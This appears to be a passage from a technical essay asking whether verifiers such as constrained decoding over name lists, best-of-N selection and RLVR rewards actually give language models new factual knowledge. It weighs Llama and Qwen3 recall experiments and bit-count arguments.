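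Llama-3.1-70B's F1 score rose from 32.3% to 46.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 20.8% to 33.0%. The researchers attribute the gains to knowledge that ordinary decoding fails to show. This surely explains part of the gains, because the list does not identify which team is Messi's. But this method gives the generator names to choose from, whereas best-of-N chooses among names the generator has already produced.

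To separate the two effects, the team repeated the test with a single list of 3.6 million names for all questions. The 70B model then scored 35.8%, so forcing it to use valid names accounted for 3.5 points and narrowing the list for the other 10.2. For the 8B model, valid names accounted for more of the gain than narrowing did, 8.3 points compared with 3.9.

Narrowing the list of possible answers can convey a lot of information. Picking one name from 3.6 million takes about 21.8 bits. If a relation has only 1,000 possible answers, the shorter list provides 11.8 of those bits, and the other 10 must come from the model. By comparison, perfect selection among 1,000 samples conveys at most 10 bits.

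The information in the list also seems to help when the model is not forced to use it. For relations with short enough lists, the researchers put the names in the prompt instead. The 8B model scored 32.5% this way and 33.0% with constrained decoding.

In one example, the database may have supplied part of the answer. When asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of, a model answered "marble" without the list and "Tuckahoe marble" with it. The researchers count this as knowledge that the scoring had missed. But if Tuckahoe was the only marble on the list, the model needed to know only that the arch was marble, and the database supplied "Tuckahoe".

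### Looking for a fact that the verifier passed on

None of these experiments shows a verifier giving a generator a fact it demonstrably lacked. Showing this would require facts known to be missing from the generator's training data, such as invented ones, but all of these recall tests used real facts.

The strongest candidate for a verifier adding knowledge is perfect selection in Gekhman and colleagues' study. On a fifth of the questions, the answer key selected a final answer that neither the generator nor the probe could single out. If the generator was only guessing, the deciding information came from the key, and the system would have gained knowledge, but only while the key was available.

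RLVR could make such a transfer permanent for its training questions. Yang and colleagues found that rewards rose on questions the model had not answered correctly in any of 128 samples. One would expect this whether the verifier was confirming lucky guesses or GRPO was strengthening faint memories, and the experiment was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a verifier that compares a response with retrieved documents and gives a reward of 0 if it finds an error and 1 otherwise. The reward is meant to make false statements less likely while keeping right answers and admissions of ignorance, not to pass on facts from the documents. A 0 indicates that something in the response was wrong but doesn't give the training algorithm the right answer.

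Zhang and colleagues' training set would be a good place to look for a lasting transfer. Their 731 training questions were the ones most likely to concern facts that Qwen3 had never seen. With 16 samples on each of three passes, the model had about 48 chances to guess each answer, which is plenty for a film's genre but very few for the name of an obscure director. If accuracy on the genre questions rose well above what the model could get by guessing the most common genres, while accuracy on the director questions stayed near zero, the model would probably have learned the genres from the verifier's verdicts.
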